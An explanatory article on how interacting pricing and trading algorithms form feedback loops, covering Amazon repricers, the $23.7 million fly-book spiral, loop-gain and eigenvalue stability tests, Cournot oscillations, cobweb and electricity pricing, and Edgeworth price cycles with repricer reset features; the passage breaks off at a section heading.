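# Runaway feedback loops among interacting pricing and trading algorithms

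## How pricing and trading programs come to react to one another

Computer programs set many of the prices in online shops and at petrol stations, and place a large share of orders on stock exchanges. Programs that trade at very high speed accounted for about 30% of share trading in the United Kingdom and possibly over 60% in the United States, according to the foreword to the UK Government Office for Science's *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (2012).

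Pricing and trading programs usually take in the prices or trades of other participants as well as costs and demand. Each program has a reaction rule, fixed or learned, that turns these inputs into its next price or trade. The other participants are often programs too, so each program responds to outputs that its own earlier output influenced, which creates a feedback loop. Most of these loops are harmless, and ordinary competition between shops works through them, but some drive prices to levels that none of the programs' owners would have chosen.

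### From a rival's price to one's own

A repricer is software that automatically resets an online seller's price, usually in response to rivals' prices. Amazon's *Price Adjustment Automation Workflows Guide* describes the steps. The seller's software subscribes to notices that Amazon sends when the top 20 offers for an item change, when another retailer's price for it changes, or when the Featured Offer (the one a customer gets by clicking "Add to Cart") or its price changes. The software collects a notice, works out what has changed, applies the seller's rule, submits a new price, and then checks for the next notice. Amazon's *Notification Type Values* adds that Amazon ranks the 20 offers by price plus shipping, less any loyalty points.

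If the seller's offer is among those 20, Amazon reports the new price to the rivals. Their software goes through the same steps, and the seller soon receives a notice caused in part by its own price change.

Amazon explains to sellers that its free tool can match the Featured Offer price or stay above or below it by a set amount or percentage. According to Amazon's *Automate pricing*, updates under an existing rule usually take less than 15 minutes. The seller must set a minimum price, but a maximum is optional. Without a maximum, the tool keeps the offer from going significantly above recent prices, which is a weaker limit than a fixed ceiling because recent prices can themselves rise gradually.

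In 2016, researchers at Northeastern University who tracked more than 16,000 items on Amazon reported that sellers with pricing algorithms changed their prices tens or even hundreds of times a day, according to the news outlet The Markup. Those sellers were also more likely to win the Featured Offer, which gives sellers a reason to use the algorithms.

### From an order book to an order

Most trading programs read an order book, the list of all buy and sell orders waiting in a market, rather than looking up a named rival's price. More than half of the world's financial markets use one, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). Each order in the book has a price and a size. The highest buy price is the bid, the lowest sell price is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A new order that has no match joins the book as a limit order. A market order is matched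 at once and uses up the best-priced waiting orders one after another until it is complete.

An example from Gould and colleagues shows how a sale can move the price. The bid is $1.50 and the ask is $1.53. A trader immediately sells four lots (a lot is the smallest amount the market allows), two at $1.50, one at $1.49 and one at $1.48. The sale uses up the buy orders at $1.50 and $1.49, so the bid falls to $1.48. The midpoint between bid and ask drops from $1.515 to $1.505, and the spread widens from three cents to five.

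Other programs detect the change almost at once, because exchanges send out electronic feeds of the prices and volumes in the book, as *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) describes. A program that sells when the midpoint falls will now sell, although nobody has learnt anything new about the asset, and that sale changes the book again.

Price impact is how far a trade of a given size moves the price. In the example, a sale of four lots moved the midpoint by one cent. *The price impact of order book events* (2009) found that limit orders have an impact similar to that of market orders, though somewhat smaller, and that cancelling a waiting buy order removes upward pressure on the price. A program can therefore move the price, and trigger other programs, without trading.

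Liquidity is how much participants can trade at once without moving the price far. If ten lots had been waiting at $1.50, the same sale would have left the bid unchanged. Gould and colleagues say the term is difficult to define formally and instead use three properties that the economist Albert Kyle identified in 1985: the cost of buying and soon selling again, the order size needed to move the price, and the speed at which prices recover from a random shock. The speed of recovery matters a good deal for feedback loops, because the next program has little to react to if the order book refills quickly.

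Much of the liquidity comes from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell. A market maker who buys at $1.50 and sells at $1.53 earns the three-cent difference. The Government Office for Science found that high-speed traders had taken over most of this work in shares and futures by 2012. They typically hold small positions and little capital, and they have no obligation to keep offering prices when markets are under stress. The office credited computer-based trading with improving liquidity overall, but saw more potential for liquidity to disappear from time to time.

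A fall in price can force traders who have borrowed money to sell. Leverage is the use of borrowed money to hold a larger position. A fund with $100 of its own and $400 of loans holds $500 of shares, and loses half its own money if they fall by 10%. Margin is the amount of their own money that traders must keep against such a position. If the lender requires 20%, the fund, which now has $50 against $450 of shares, must find more cash or sell $200 worth, whatever its managers think of the shares.

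### The shock and the loop that enlarges it

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input, which can amplify or dampen the system's behaviour. Positive feedback pushes a price further in the direction it has already moved, as when a fall sets off automatic sales that lower the price again. Negative feedback pushes the price back, as when a fall brings in bargain hunters whose purchases raise it. Despite its name, positive feedback is the kind to worry about in a falling market.

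Zigrand, Shin and Beunza (2011), in *Feedback effects and changes in the diversity of trading strategies*, attribute positive feedback in finance to the fact that prices both reflect what traders have done and prompt their next trades. Limits on leverage have long given prices this second role. In computer trading, the link between prices and trades is more mechanical and immediate.

The simplest case is a series of stop-loss orders at different prices. A stop-loss order is a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level. One large sale pushes the price through the highest of these levels and triggers the order there. The sale from that order pushes the price through the next level and triggers another. If one of the sales is too small to move the price to the next level, programs that sell into any falling price may push the price the rest of the way.

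Suppose bad news lowers a price by $1, and the selling that follows lowers it by another 50 cents. That second drop prompts more selling, which lowers the price by 25 cents, and so on, with each round half the size of the one before. The price falls by $2 in total, $1 from the news and $1 from the loop. The loop gain, g, is the price change that comes back after one trip round the loop divided by the initial change, here 0.5. The amplification factor is the total move divided by the shock, here 2. For a simple loop like this one, with g at least 0 and less than 1, it equals 1/(1 − g). If g were 0.9, the same $1 shock would lower the price by $10 in total. Once g reaches 1, the rounds no longer shrink and the sum has no limit.

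Zigrand and colleagues use the term "endogenous risk" for the risk that amplifying loops add to the risk already in the fundamentals. The two are distinct in theory but can rarely be separated in actual price records. During the pandemic lockdowns, The Markup charted a five-pound bag of rice on Amazon whose price swung between $10 and as much as $60 within two months. There was a real shock, since households suddenly ate at home and producers of staple foods could not raise output quickly. The Markup also blames repricers competing for the Featured Offer. That is plausible, but a price chart shows only the combined effect of the shock and the loop. Working out how much of the extra $50 came from the repricers would require knowing what the same rush of demand would have done to the price without them.

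### Spirals, oscillations and crashes

Feedback loops in markets go wrong in roughly three ways.

In a spiral, prices keep moving in one direction and nothing inside the loop stops them, as when two repricing programs raised the price of a textbook on fly genetics to about $24 million.

In an oscillation, prices repeatedly rise and fall instead of continuing in one direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a thought experiment in which a few insurers' customers all shop through software agents. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and the agents switch to it all at once. The surge in demand leads it to raise its price, so the agents move to whichever insurer is now cheapest, which then raises its price too. This is not an observed case, but it needs nothing more unusual than customers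 who respond quickly and at the same time.

In a crash with recovery, a fall in prices causes further falls for a time, then largely reverses. This happened on 6 May 2010, when US share markets temporarily lost roughly $1 trillion in value.

A crash stops on its own if the feedback loop behind it weakens as it runs, and otherwise it can spiral. According to Zigrand and colleagues, some violent loops weaken and disappear once the price has moved out of the range in which the rules respond to it, while others reinforce themselves up to a critical point. A cascade of stop-loss orders ends when there are no more orders to trigger, but a rule that always sets a price at some percentage above a rival's has no built-in stopping point unless somebody has given it a maximum.

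*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) adopts a classification in which a system tends to be stable when its parts receive both reinforcing and inhibiting signals, and unstable when they receive only one. This rule of thumb is too strict, because a thermostat stays stable with inhibiting feedback alone. Inhibiting feedback causes instability when the correction comes too late or overshoots, as it does for the insurers above.

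### Why the loop does not show in any one program

Interaction failures can look the same on a price chart as other kinds of trouble, but they have different causes. In an interaction failure, every program does what its owner intended, and the harm comes from their outputs feeding one another. A single faulty program does damage through its own error, such as a misplaced decimal point, whatever the other programs are doing. Many firms that share one wrong model make the same mistake at once, even if none responds to the others. A manipulator deliberately and temporarily distorts the market to gain an advantage.

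Real events can mix these. Firms that share a model also tend to act together, and a loop gets stronger the more participants act on it at once. Variety among participants doesn't guarantee protection either, as Zigrand and colleagues show with a riot model from the sociologist Mark Granovetter. If each of a thousand people will join only after seeing 20 others riot, nobody starts. But if 10 people riot regardless, the next 10 join once 10 are rioting, the next 10 once 20 are, and so on, then the whole crowd ends up rioting because its members differ.

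An inspector who examines programs one at a time will miss an interaction failure, because the loop gain, the factor by which each round of reactions multiplies the price, depends on the programs in combination. Suppose a seller always charges 10% more than its only rival. If the rival always charges 5% less than the seller, each full round multiplies the price by 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, and prices keep rising. If the rival charges 10% less, the multiplier is 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99, and prices slowly fall. The seller's program is the same in both cases, so the inspector cannot determine from its code alone which way prices will go.

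Zigrand and colleagues describe a fallacy of composition, in which algorithms that are each prudent produce an imprudent whole. This can happen even when the programs interact only through the market price. The Government Office for Science also concluded that self-reinforcing loops can cause significant instability in specific circumstances, even where firms have well-intentioned controls, although it had no direct evidence that high-speed trading had made markets more volatile in general.

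Testing the programs together is the obvious answer, but it is hard because a firm usually cannot see inside its rivals' programs or put them in a test environment. Where no joint test exists, Reid and colleagues suggest that the firm build plausible stand-ins, but they concede that the results then depend heavily on its assumptions about how the real programs work. Calm conditions can also mislead. London's Millennium Bridge carried walkers without trouble up to a critical number, which engineers put at 156. Beyond that, the walkers' steps and the sway of the deck began to reinforce each other. Zigrand and colleagues expect market loops to behave the same way, staying undetectable much of the time and then acting very fast.

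Better judgement by participants might help, but human overseers have a mixed record. In the share crash of October 1987, funds that sold automatically as prices fell had meant to sell almost three times as much as they did, and by the afternoon of 20 October many owners seem to have switched off their selling programs. An overseer can also start a loop by overruling a program in a crisis and ordering it to sell everything. Research on learning programs does not settle the matter either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that most work on their unstable dynamics has used small, abstract games and simple systems.

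Two questions remain. The first is which arrangements of reaction rules are unstable and what triggers the instability. The second is whether more capable programs, which might predict the loop they are part of, dampen it or amplify it.

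## Which reaction rules make prices explode, settle or oscillate

### The book about flies

The $24 million textbook is an unusually clear case of two repricers reacting to each other, because a biologist noticed it while it was still happening. In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Eisen (2011) reported in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that the site listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones at more than a million dollars each.

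Eisen worked out both sellers' reaction rules by repeatedly reloading the page. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268.

On the first day profnath asked $1,730,045.91 and bordeebook $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's blog post *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011). Each round multiplied prices by about 1.26843, so two rounds should take bordeebook to about $3.54 million, and Eisen did record $3,536,675.57 at the end of the second day. The peak of $23,698,655.93, on 18 April, is 10.78 times bordeebook's first price, which matches ten rounds of growth. Prices were doubling about every three rounds. If the same rules had started from an ordinary price of about $135, they would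 have needed about 41 rounds to reach the first prices Eisen saw, or nearly six weeks at one round a day.

Each rule probably made sense to its owner. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy in stock and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a very small margin. His preferred explanation for bordeebook's higher price is that it had no copy and would have to buy one elsewhere to fill an order, so it needed to charge well above profnath's price. It may have expected some buyers to pay extra for a well-known seller, since it had over 125,000 customer ratings in the previous year against profnath's 8,000 or so.

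On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Somebody had corrected the price but left the feedback loop in place. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found that the price had risen to $237.19 by 23 April. No whole number of rounds under the old rules would produce that figure, so one of the rules may have changed. A few days later profnath had left the listing and bordeebook was asking $956.98, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*. Another large bookseller had a copy in better condition for $197.67.

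### A test for any set of linear rules

Each seller set its price as a multiple of the other's, with no fixed dollar amount, so nothing tied either price to what the book cost or what a buyer might pay. Under such rules, prices explode if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and slide towards zero or the sellers' minimum prices if it is below 1. They stay where they are in the unlikely case that the product is exactly 1.

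Prices can also drift under rules that use fixed amounts. If one seller prices $1 below its rival and the rival prices $3 above the first seller, prices rise by $2 a round without end. They would take almost 12 million rounds to reach $23.7 million, which gives the owners more time to notice.

Many rules combine several rivals' prices with something of the seller's own, such as its costs. As long as each rule is a weighted sum plus a constant, one equation covers the whole market:

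p(t+1) = A p(t) + b

Here p(t) is the list of all sellers' prices in round t. A is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the amount seller i adds to its next price when seller j's current price is $1 higher. The list b contains the part of each seller's next price that does not depend on current prices.

Whether prices settle depends on A alone. For certain patterns of small deviations from the resting prices, one round of the rules multiplies every deviation by the same number, called an eigenvalue of A. Prices settle from every starting point only if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, because then every pattern shrinks. If any eigenvalue is larger than 1 in size, its pattern grows until it dominates the rest. A negative eigenvalue makes each deviation switch between positive and negative every round. Complex eigenvalues, which come in pairs, produce cycles that take several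 rounds.

For the book, A has zeros on its diagonal, because neither seller used its own price to set the next one, and the two multipliers in the other corners. If both sellers had updated at the same moment, the eigenvalues would have been 1.126 and −1.126, the two square roots of 1.268. Their magnitude is smaller than the loop gain of 1.268 because each simultaneous update covers only half the loop. Either number gives the same answer about whether prices explode, since the square root of a positive number exceeds 1 exactly when the number does.

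### What an anchor in costs does

Either seller could have stopped the book's price spiral alone by adding an anchor, a part of its price that does not depend on the rival's price. Suppose profnath had kept its rule, but bordeebook had given weight w to its old rival-based price and weight 1 − w to a price based on costs. The loop gain would have fallen from 1.268 to 1.268w, which is below 1 when w is below 1/1.268, or about 0.788.

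With an anchor of $50 and w = 0.7, the loop gain is 0.888 and the anchor adds $15 each round. Bordeebook's resting price P satisfies P = 0.888P + 15, which gives about $134. If the price starts elsewhere, its distance from $134 halves about every six rounds.

A stable price can still be unreasonable. The $134 price is more than two and a half times the anchor because the loop amplifies the $15 nearly ninefold. The price would settle at about $68 with w = 0.5 and at over $1,000 with w = 0.78. A firm that checks only whether its prices converge would approve all three settings.

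### More rivals, moving at once

An anchor does not help if sellers overcorrect. In a model by the nineteenth-century economist Augustin Cournot, firms choose how much of an identical product to make, and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm makes its best response, the quantity that would earn it the most if its rivals repeated their last quantities. When demand is a straight line, a firm's best response falls by half a unit for every extra unit its rivals make.

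Suppose n firms each make one unit too much. Every firm faces n − 1 extra units from its rivals, so they all cut back at once and end up (n − 1)/2 units below the resting level. The eigenvalue for this pattern is therefore −(n − 1)/2. It is −0.5 with two firms, which converge, and −1 with three, which oscillate forever. With four firms it is −1.5, so each swing is 50% larger than the last. Theocharis published this result in 1960. Puu (2008) notes that the economist Palander had presented a substantial part of the argument at a conference in 1936.

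In a three-firm example with no costs, the price is $120 minus total output. The firms are in equilibrium when each makes 30 units, at a price of $30. If each makes 40 instead, the price is zero, and each firm's best response to its rivals' 80 units is 20. When each makes 20, the price jumps to $60, and the best response to rivals' 40 units is 40 again. The cycle repeats because each firm expects its rivals to repeat their last output, but they all change it.

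Outputs can still settle if each firm moves only part of the way to its best response in each round. If each covers a fraction s of the distance, the eigenvalue becomes 1 − s(n + 1)/2, and outputs settle when s is below 4/(n + 1). Four firms must therefore move less than 80% of the way, and ten firms less than about 36%. If firms adjust continuously, outputs settle however many firms there are, because each step is too small to reach the limit. McManus and Quandt corrected Theocharis along these lines in 1961, as Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) recount. *The Stability of the Cournot Oligopoly Solution* (Fisher, 1961) also analysed speeds of adjustment.

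The timing of firms' updates matters as much as the number of firms. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, point out that firms reach equilibrium when they update one at a time. The instability arises only when they update together. This could matter in practice for online sellers, since a change in one offer can send a notice to many rivals' software at about the same time.

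Variety in the rules can also make a market more stable. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) finds that when firms decide in different ways, adding competitors may enlarge the range of stable settings. The threshold of three firms is also a special case in *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011), where firms can switch between simple and more sophisticated rules. The number of rivals is therefore a poor guide to a market's stability unless one also knows how and when they react.

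### Delay

A correction that works well with current information can overshoot with old information. Suppose a seller's price is $10 above its target and the seller removes a share k of the gap in each round. If the seller reacts to the current gap, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − k, so the price settles for any k between 0 and 2. With k = 1, the gap is gone after one round.

If the seller instead reacts to the gap from one round earlier, still with k = 1, the price oscillates. When a $10 gap first appears, the seller does nothing, because the earlier figure showed no gap. In the next round it cuts the price by $10 and hits the target. But the figure it then acts on still shows a $10 gap, so it cuts another $10 and ends up $10 too low. The gap runs 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and then repeats indefinitely. The price settles only if k is below 1, or below about 0.62 if the information is two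 rounds old.

The relevant measure of delay is the number of pricing rounds it spans. A repricer that acts every 15 minutes on hour-old prices is four rounds behind, while one that acts once a day on hour-old prices is only 1/24 of a round behind. Repricing more often without also getting newer price data can therefore destabilise a loop that used to settle.

### Floors and ceilings

No real price or quantity can grow for ever, so a limit determines where an unstable loop ends up. A spiral usually ends at a fixed extreme. If bordeebook had set a maximum of $200, its price would have climbed to $200 and stayed there, with profnath's at $199.66. Both prices would have been too high but steady, and a buyer would have seen nothing strange on the page.

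An alternating loop instead ends in a bounded cycle. Suppose the four firms in the earlier example each make 30 units, where the resting level is 24. Each firm's output then goes to 15, 37.5, 3.75 and about 54 units, and the next best response would be negative. Since output cannot be negative, all four stop production. With no rivals producing, each firm's best response is 60 units, and after that it is zero again. Liu and colleagues proved that, with straight-line demand and outputs that cannot go below zero, simultaneous best responses always end in either an equilibrium or a cycle that repeats every two rounds, even when the firms have different costs.

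Price limits are still useful because they cap the harm and are easy to install. But they do not change the loop gain between the limits, so if someone resets a price by hand, it will climb back to the ceiling.

### When the reaction is a trade

A trading loop has one more link than a pricing loop, because a price move triggers trades and those trades move the price again. Suppose programs together sell 40,000 shares for every $1 the price falls, and selling 100,000 shares lowers the price by $1. Each $1 fall then causes a further fall of 40 cents, so the loop gain g is 0.4.

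The total move follows in two lines. It consists of the original shock plus whatever the loop adds, and the loop adds g for each dollar of the total:

total = shock + g × total

total = shock/(1 − g)

Adding the rounds one by one, shock × (1 + g + g² + ...), gives the same answer. With g = 0.4, a $1 shock becomes a $1.67 fall. The loop accounts for a share g of the final move, here 40%. The formula also gives the price of the anchored book, with the anchor's $15 in place of the shock.

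The result is very sensitive to liquidity, even if the selling programs don't change. If half the waiting buy orders disappear, the same sales move the price twice as far, g rises to 0.8, and the $1 shock becomes a fall of $5. If half of the remaining orders disappear too, g rises to 1.6, and the formula gives a meaningless negative number because each round is larger than the last.

Buyers who respond to falling prices reduce the loop gain. If bargain hunters buy 30,000 shares for every $1 fall, as quickly as the programs sell 40,000, net selling is only 10,000 shares and the gain drops by three quarters. In the market with g = 0.8, the gain becomes 0.2 and the fall shrinks from $5 to $1.25. Buyers who need an hour to decide don't reduce the gain during the first few minutes.

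### The cobweb and the electricity grid

Farmers decide how much to plant from this year's price but sell the crop at next year's, a delay that no software can remove. Economists call the resulting price pattern a cobweb, after the shape it traces on a supply and demand diagram. Suppose farmers grow 8 more tonnes for every $1 the price rises, and buyers take 10 more tonnes for every $1 it falls. If a bad harvest puts the price $5 above its resting level, farmers grow 40 extra tonnes the next year, which pushes the price to $4 below that level. The year after, the price is $3.20 above it.

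The loop gain is -8/10, negative because a high price leads to a low one. Prices settle if supply responds less strongly to price than demand does. If farmers grew 12 extra tonnes per dollar instead of 8, the $5 deviation would grow to $6, then $7.20, and so on.

*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) models a cobweb in electricity pricing, where a grid passes the changing wholesale price straight on to consumers. Wholesale markets in most of the United States set a new price every five minutes. The grid operator does not know how consumers will respond, so in the simplest version of the model it assumes that demand will stay the same as in the last interval and sets the price at the cost of supplying one more unit at that level. When the price is high, consumers switch appliances off. The operator then expects low demand and announces a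 low price, and consumers switch the appliances back on.

Elasticity is the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1% change in price. Roozbehani and colleagues proved that this market is stable if consumers' elasticity divided by producers' elasticity stays below 1 at every price. This ratio is the size of the loop gain in percentage terms. If a 1% price rise cuts demand by 0.6%, and producers' elasticity is 0.8, the next price falls by about 0.6/0.8, or 0.75%. The market can also be stable without meeting this condition. In one of their examples the ratio was 2, and a broader version of the test still proved the market stable.

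They also derived a ceiling on volatility in a stable market, C/(1 − θ), where θ is the largest value of the ratio and C depends on the size of the outside disturbances. This has the same form as the amplification factor but describes a worst case. A single shock to an alternating loop partly cancels itself, but a series of shocks that alternate in step with the loop builds up as it would in a spiral.

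Their simulations covered 24 hours of five-minute prices and compared each market with one in which demand ignored the price. Real-time pricing made the market 51 times as volatile in one simulation and 2.3 times as volatile in another with different cost and demand curves. These figures depend heavily on the chosen curves, and the model leaves out congested lines, limits on generating capacity and uncertain supply, so they don't predict how volatile an actual grid would be. A more informative set of runs varied the share of demand that ignored the price, and the market became more volatile as that share fell.

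Forecasting from several past intervals, instead of only the last, stabilised the simulated markets from every starting point only when θ was very close to 1, and failed to do so above 1.05. When the markets started close to the resting price, such forecasts still worked up to a θ of about 3. Limits on how quickly consumers change their use would also steady the system, much as partial adjustment does for Cournot's firms. Roozbehani and colleagues caution, however, that responsive consumers may be worth having when supply is unreliable. Suppressing every reaction to price would also defeat the purpose of real-time pricing.

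### Where linear theory fails

The eigenvalue test assumes that each participant reacts in the same proportion to small and large changes. This is nearly true of any smooth rule close to a resting price, so the test reliably shows whether small deviations fade, but it is a weak guide to large ones. If stop-loss orders cluster between $90 and $92, the loop gain may be close to zero at $100 and well above 1 at $91. A calculation based on trading around $100 would then show a stable market, even though a $9 drop would take the price to a level where further declines amplify themselves.

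Small deviations can also grow before they fade. Suppose that each of two traders' errors halves every round on its own, but the first trader also adds four times the second's latest error to its own. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so both errors eventually die out. But a $1 error by the second trader gives the first an error of $4 in each of the next two rounds before it starts to shrink. A trader who runs out of money at a loss of $3 would do so before the errors fade.

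Some rules have no steady slope to measure. A seller that undercuts its rivals in small steps and then jumps back up follows two different rules, and the theory doesn't cover the jump between them. Learning programs revise their reaction rules as they go, so the matrix A changes while prices are still responding to it.

The conditions below, derived in this section, apply to linear rules and to small deviations under curved rules. The electricity condition also applies to large deviations.

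| Structure | Prices or outputs settle if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, each pricing at a multiple of the other's price | The product of the multiples is below 1, though they then settle at zero or a minimum price | Upward spiral; no movement if the product is exactly 1 |
| The same, with weight w on the rival-based price and the rest on costs | w × the product is below 1 (for the fly book, w below about 0.788) | Upward spiral above that limit |
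| Any number of sellers with linear rules, p(t+1) = A p(t) + b | Every eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in size | Spiral, drift or oscillation |
| n Cournot firms, all making best responses at once | n is 2 | Endless oscillation with 3, growing swings with more |
| The same firms, each moving a fraction s of the way | s is below 4/(n + 1) | Oscillation |
| The same firms, updating one at a time | Always | |
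| Correction of strength k, based on current prices | k is between 0 and 2 | Oscillation from 2 upwards |
| Correction of strength k, based on prices one round old | k is between 0 and 1 | Cycles of about six rounds at k = 1, growing above it |
| An unstable loop with a floor and a ceiling | The loop is a spiral, which stops at the limit | Bounded cycle if the loop alternates |
| Trades triggered by price moves | g, the shares sold per $1 fall × the price impact per share, is below 1 | A fall that continues until selling stops or buyers arrive |
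| Cobweb | Supply responds less to price than demand does | Oscillation |
| Real-time electricity prices | Consumers' elasticity is below producers' at every price (sufficient, not necessary) | Possibly large swings |

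## Why sellers undercut step by step and then jump back up

In some markets, sellers undercut each other in small steps until one makes a large price increase, called the reset, and the others follow. Then the undercutting starts again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth, who proposed it in 1925. The pattern can arise even when every seller makes its most profitable choice at every step, although it looks like a software fault on a chart.

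Edgeworth's explanation assumed that no single firm could produce enough to serve the whole market. Maskin and Tirole, in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988), showed that the cycle can occur without such limits.

### A full cycle in dollars

In their model, two firms sell an identical product and take turns setting their prices. Each firm's price stays fixed for two moves, until its next turn. All buyers go to the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Prices must lie on a grid, such as whole cents. Each firm's reaction rule depends only on the rival's current price, not on who started a price war or how long it has lasted. A pair of rules is an equilibrium if, at every price a rival might set, neither firm could earn more by using a different rule.

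Maskin and Tirole give an example with seven possible prices. Converted to whole dollars, the prices run from $0 to $6. The product costs nothing to make, and the number of buyers is 6 minus the price. The cheaper firm therefore earns $5 at a price of $1 or $5, $8 at $2 or $4, and $9 at $3, the price a monopolist would choose.

In the cycling equilibrium, a firm that faces a price of $5 or $6 charges $4. If it faces any price from $4 down to $1, it undercuts by a dollar. If it faces $0, it resets to $5 with a probability of about 0.7 and otherwise charges $0 too. That probability applies when firms value future profits almost as much as current ones. The table shows two firms, A and B, from one reset to the next.

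| Move | Price change | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A resets to $5 while B is still at $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | B goes to $4 | $0 | $8 |
| 3 | A goes to $3 | $9 | $0 |
| 4 | B goes to $2 | $0 | $8 |
| 5 | A goes to $1 | $5 | $0 |
| 6 | B goes to $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 7 | A resets to $5 (70%) or goes to $0 (30%) | $0 | $0 |

A earns $14 over the cycle and B earns $16. If A does not reset on move 7, B has the same choice on move 8, and so on. These waits add 0.43 moves on average, so a cycle lasts about 6.43 moves and each firm earns an average of $2.33 per move. Together they earn 52% of what a monopolist would.

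### Why firms keep cutting and then wait

On move 4, B faces a price of $3. If B matches it, B takes half the $9, or $4.50, but A still cuts to $2 on the next move. B then earns nothing, then $5 by cutting to $1, then nothing when A goes to $0, for a total of $9.50 over four moves. If B undercuts to $2 instead, it earns $8 over two moves and reaches the bottom of the cycle two moves sooner. Two average moves are worth $4.67, so undercutting earns B about $3 more. Each firm cuts because it correctly expects the other to cut anyway. Maskin and Tirole call this mistrust "a self-justifying attitude".

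B cuts its price from $1 to $0, even though it earns nothing at $0, because A might then raise its price first.

Both firms want prices to go back up, but the one that raises its price loses all its buyers until the other has undercut it. Suppose B's price is $0 and it is A's turn. A will earn nothing on this move or the next, whatever it does. If A resets, B goes to $4, and A then earns $14 over four moves. If A waits and B resets, A undercuts B's $5 and earns $16 over four moves. A firm earns an average of $9.33 over four moves, so A earns $4.67 more than average if it resets and $6.67 more if B does. If A waits and B does not reset, A is back where it started. Waiting is therefore as good as resetting when B resets with probability 4.67/6.67, or 0.7.

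The reset comes at an unpredictable time. Firm A would wait if it knew that B would reset on its next turn, and would reset at once if it knew that B never would. So when both firms use the same rule, the rule has to make the reset random, or at least one firm would have a reason to change its rule.

### When cycles can happen, and when prices stay put

The firms must be patient. Maskin and Tirole measure patience by a discount factor, the value today of a dollar earned one move later. At 10% interest a year and one move every 15 minutes, this factor is about 0.999997, so repricers meet the condition almost automatically. Firms that ignored the future altogether would end up pricing very close to cost.

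The firms in the model must also take turns setting prices. If they set them simultaneously, they earn almost no profit. To test this assumption, Maskin and Tirole let firms choose when to move. Firms that started out moving together ended up alternating because it earned them more. On Amazon, a seller responds when notified of the other's price change, so the two roughly take turns without planning to.

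The products must be close enough substitutes for a small price cut to win many buyers, but this condition is less strict than in the model. Noel (2004), in *Edgeworth Cycles and Focal Prices*, used a computer to search for equilibria and found cycles in many settings with three firms, differentiated products or limited capacity.

Even when all three conditions hold, prices may not cycle. The seven-price example also has an equilibrium in which both firms charge $3 forever. If one firm cuts to $2, the other goes to $1, and the price war lasts until one of them returns to $3. The firm that started it earns $8 and then nothing for two moves. Staying at $3 would have earned it $13.50 over the same three moves. Costs, demand and patience are the same in both equilibria, which differ only in how each firm expects the other to respond to a price of $3.

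Maskin and Tirole favour the constant monopoly price, because firms in any other symmetric equilibrium would gain by agreeing to switch to it. That argument assumes firms can renegotiate, openly or tacitly, so it is weaker for sellers who have never met and who change their software settings separately.

### Resets sold as a software feature

The 2016 Northeastern University study by Chen, Mislove and Wilson had already shown that repricing on Amazon was fast enough for such cycles. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (2026) measured how repricing software affects prices, using data from a company that sells it to Amazon sellers. Sellers who started using the software cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%.

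These estimates come from an event study of 27,314 offers, which compares prices for each offer before and after the seller switched the software on. Sellers did this on different dates, which separates the effect from changes that hit all offers on the same day. In the 15 days before activation, the sellers' prices hardly moved. On the day of activation they dropped by about 7%, while the Featured Offer price stayed the same. Two months later, the sellers' prices were about 15% lower and the Featured Offer price about 9% lower. Apparently, the software undercuts the best price straight away and rivals respond over the following weeks. The study cannot rule out that some sellers switched the software on because they expected tougher competition, although the flat prices beforehand make this less likely.

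A seller whose software only undercuts does badly against a rival with the same software, since both prices soon reach their minimums. Repricing companies therefore offer resetting strategies, which undercut but regularly raise the price so that rivals may raise theirs too. Musolff looked through the settings of well-known repricers and found that all offered undercutting and most offered resets. Informed lets a seller choose "Use max price" for when a rival's price drops below the seller's minimum. In one seller's settings, SellerSnap's "Yo-Yo" rule raises the price to its maximum for 20 minutes in every 180. Other tools reset at night, when a high price loses few sales.

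The software these sellers use resets at a set price or time, so the other seller can predict the reset, whereas Maskin and Tirole's firms choose the moment at random.

In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, resets eventually raised both rivals' prices and market prices by 11.4%, according to Musolff. In the ten-day period when the resets began, the resetting sellers' highest price rose by about 13%, but rivals' highest prices did not rise in response. They were about 3% higher after 60 days and 8% higher after 90. Because software can respond within minutes, this slow rise may come partly from rival sellers changing their settings or adopting new tools, as well as from programs that automatically followed each reset. In more crowded markets, the effect on rivals was weaker and less clear.

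Amazon may help price resets succeed. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a working paper by Eunsun Kim, who recorded prices at major online retailers every couple of hours. When a rival raised a price, Amazon became more likely to raise its own.

Cycles were rare in Musolff's data, even though every product in the sample had at least one seller using a repricer. Exactly one offer for a product was cycling in 1.49% of the observed time. This figure is probably too low, because his detection program counts a cycle only if the price falls in at least seven steps and the cycle is part of a run of at least four. When at least one offer was cycling, there was a 35% chance that two were, far higher than we would expect if the program were picking up random price movements.

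### An undercutter meets a resetter

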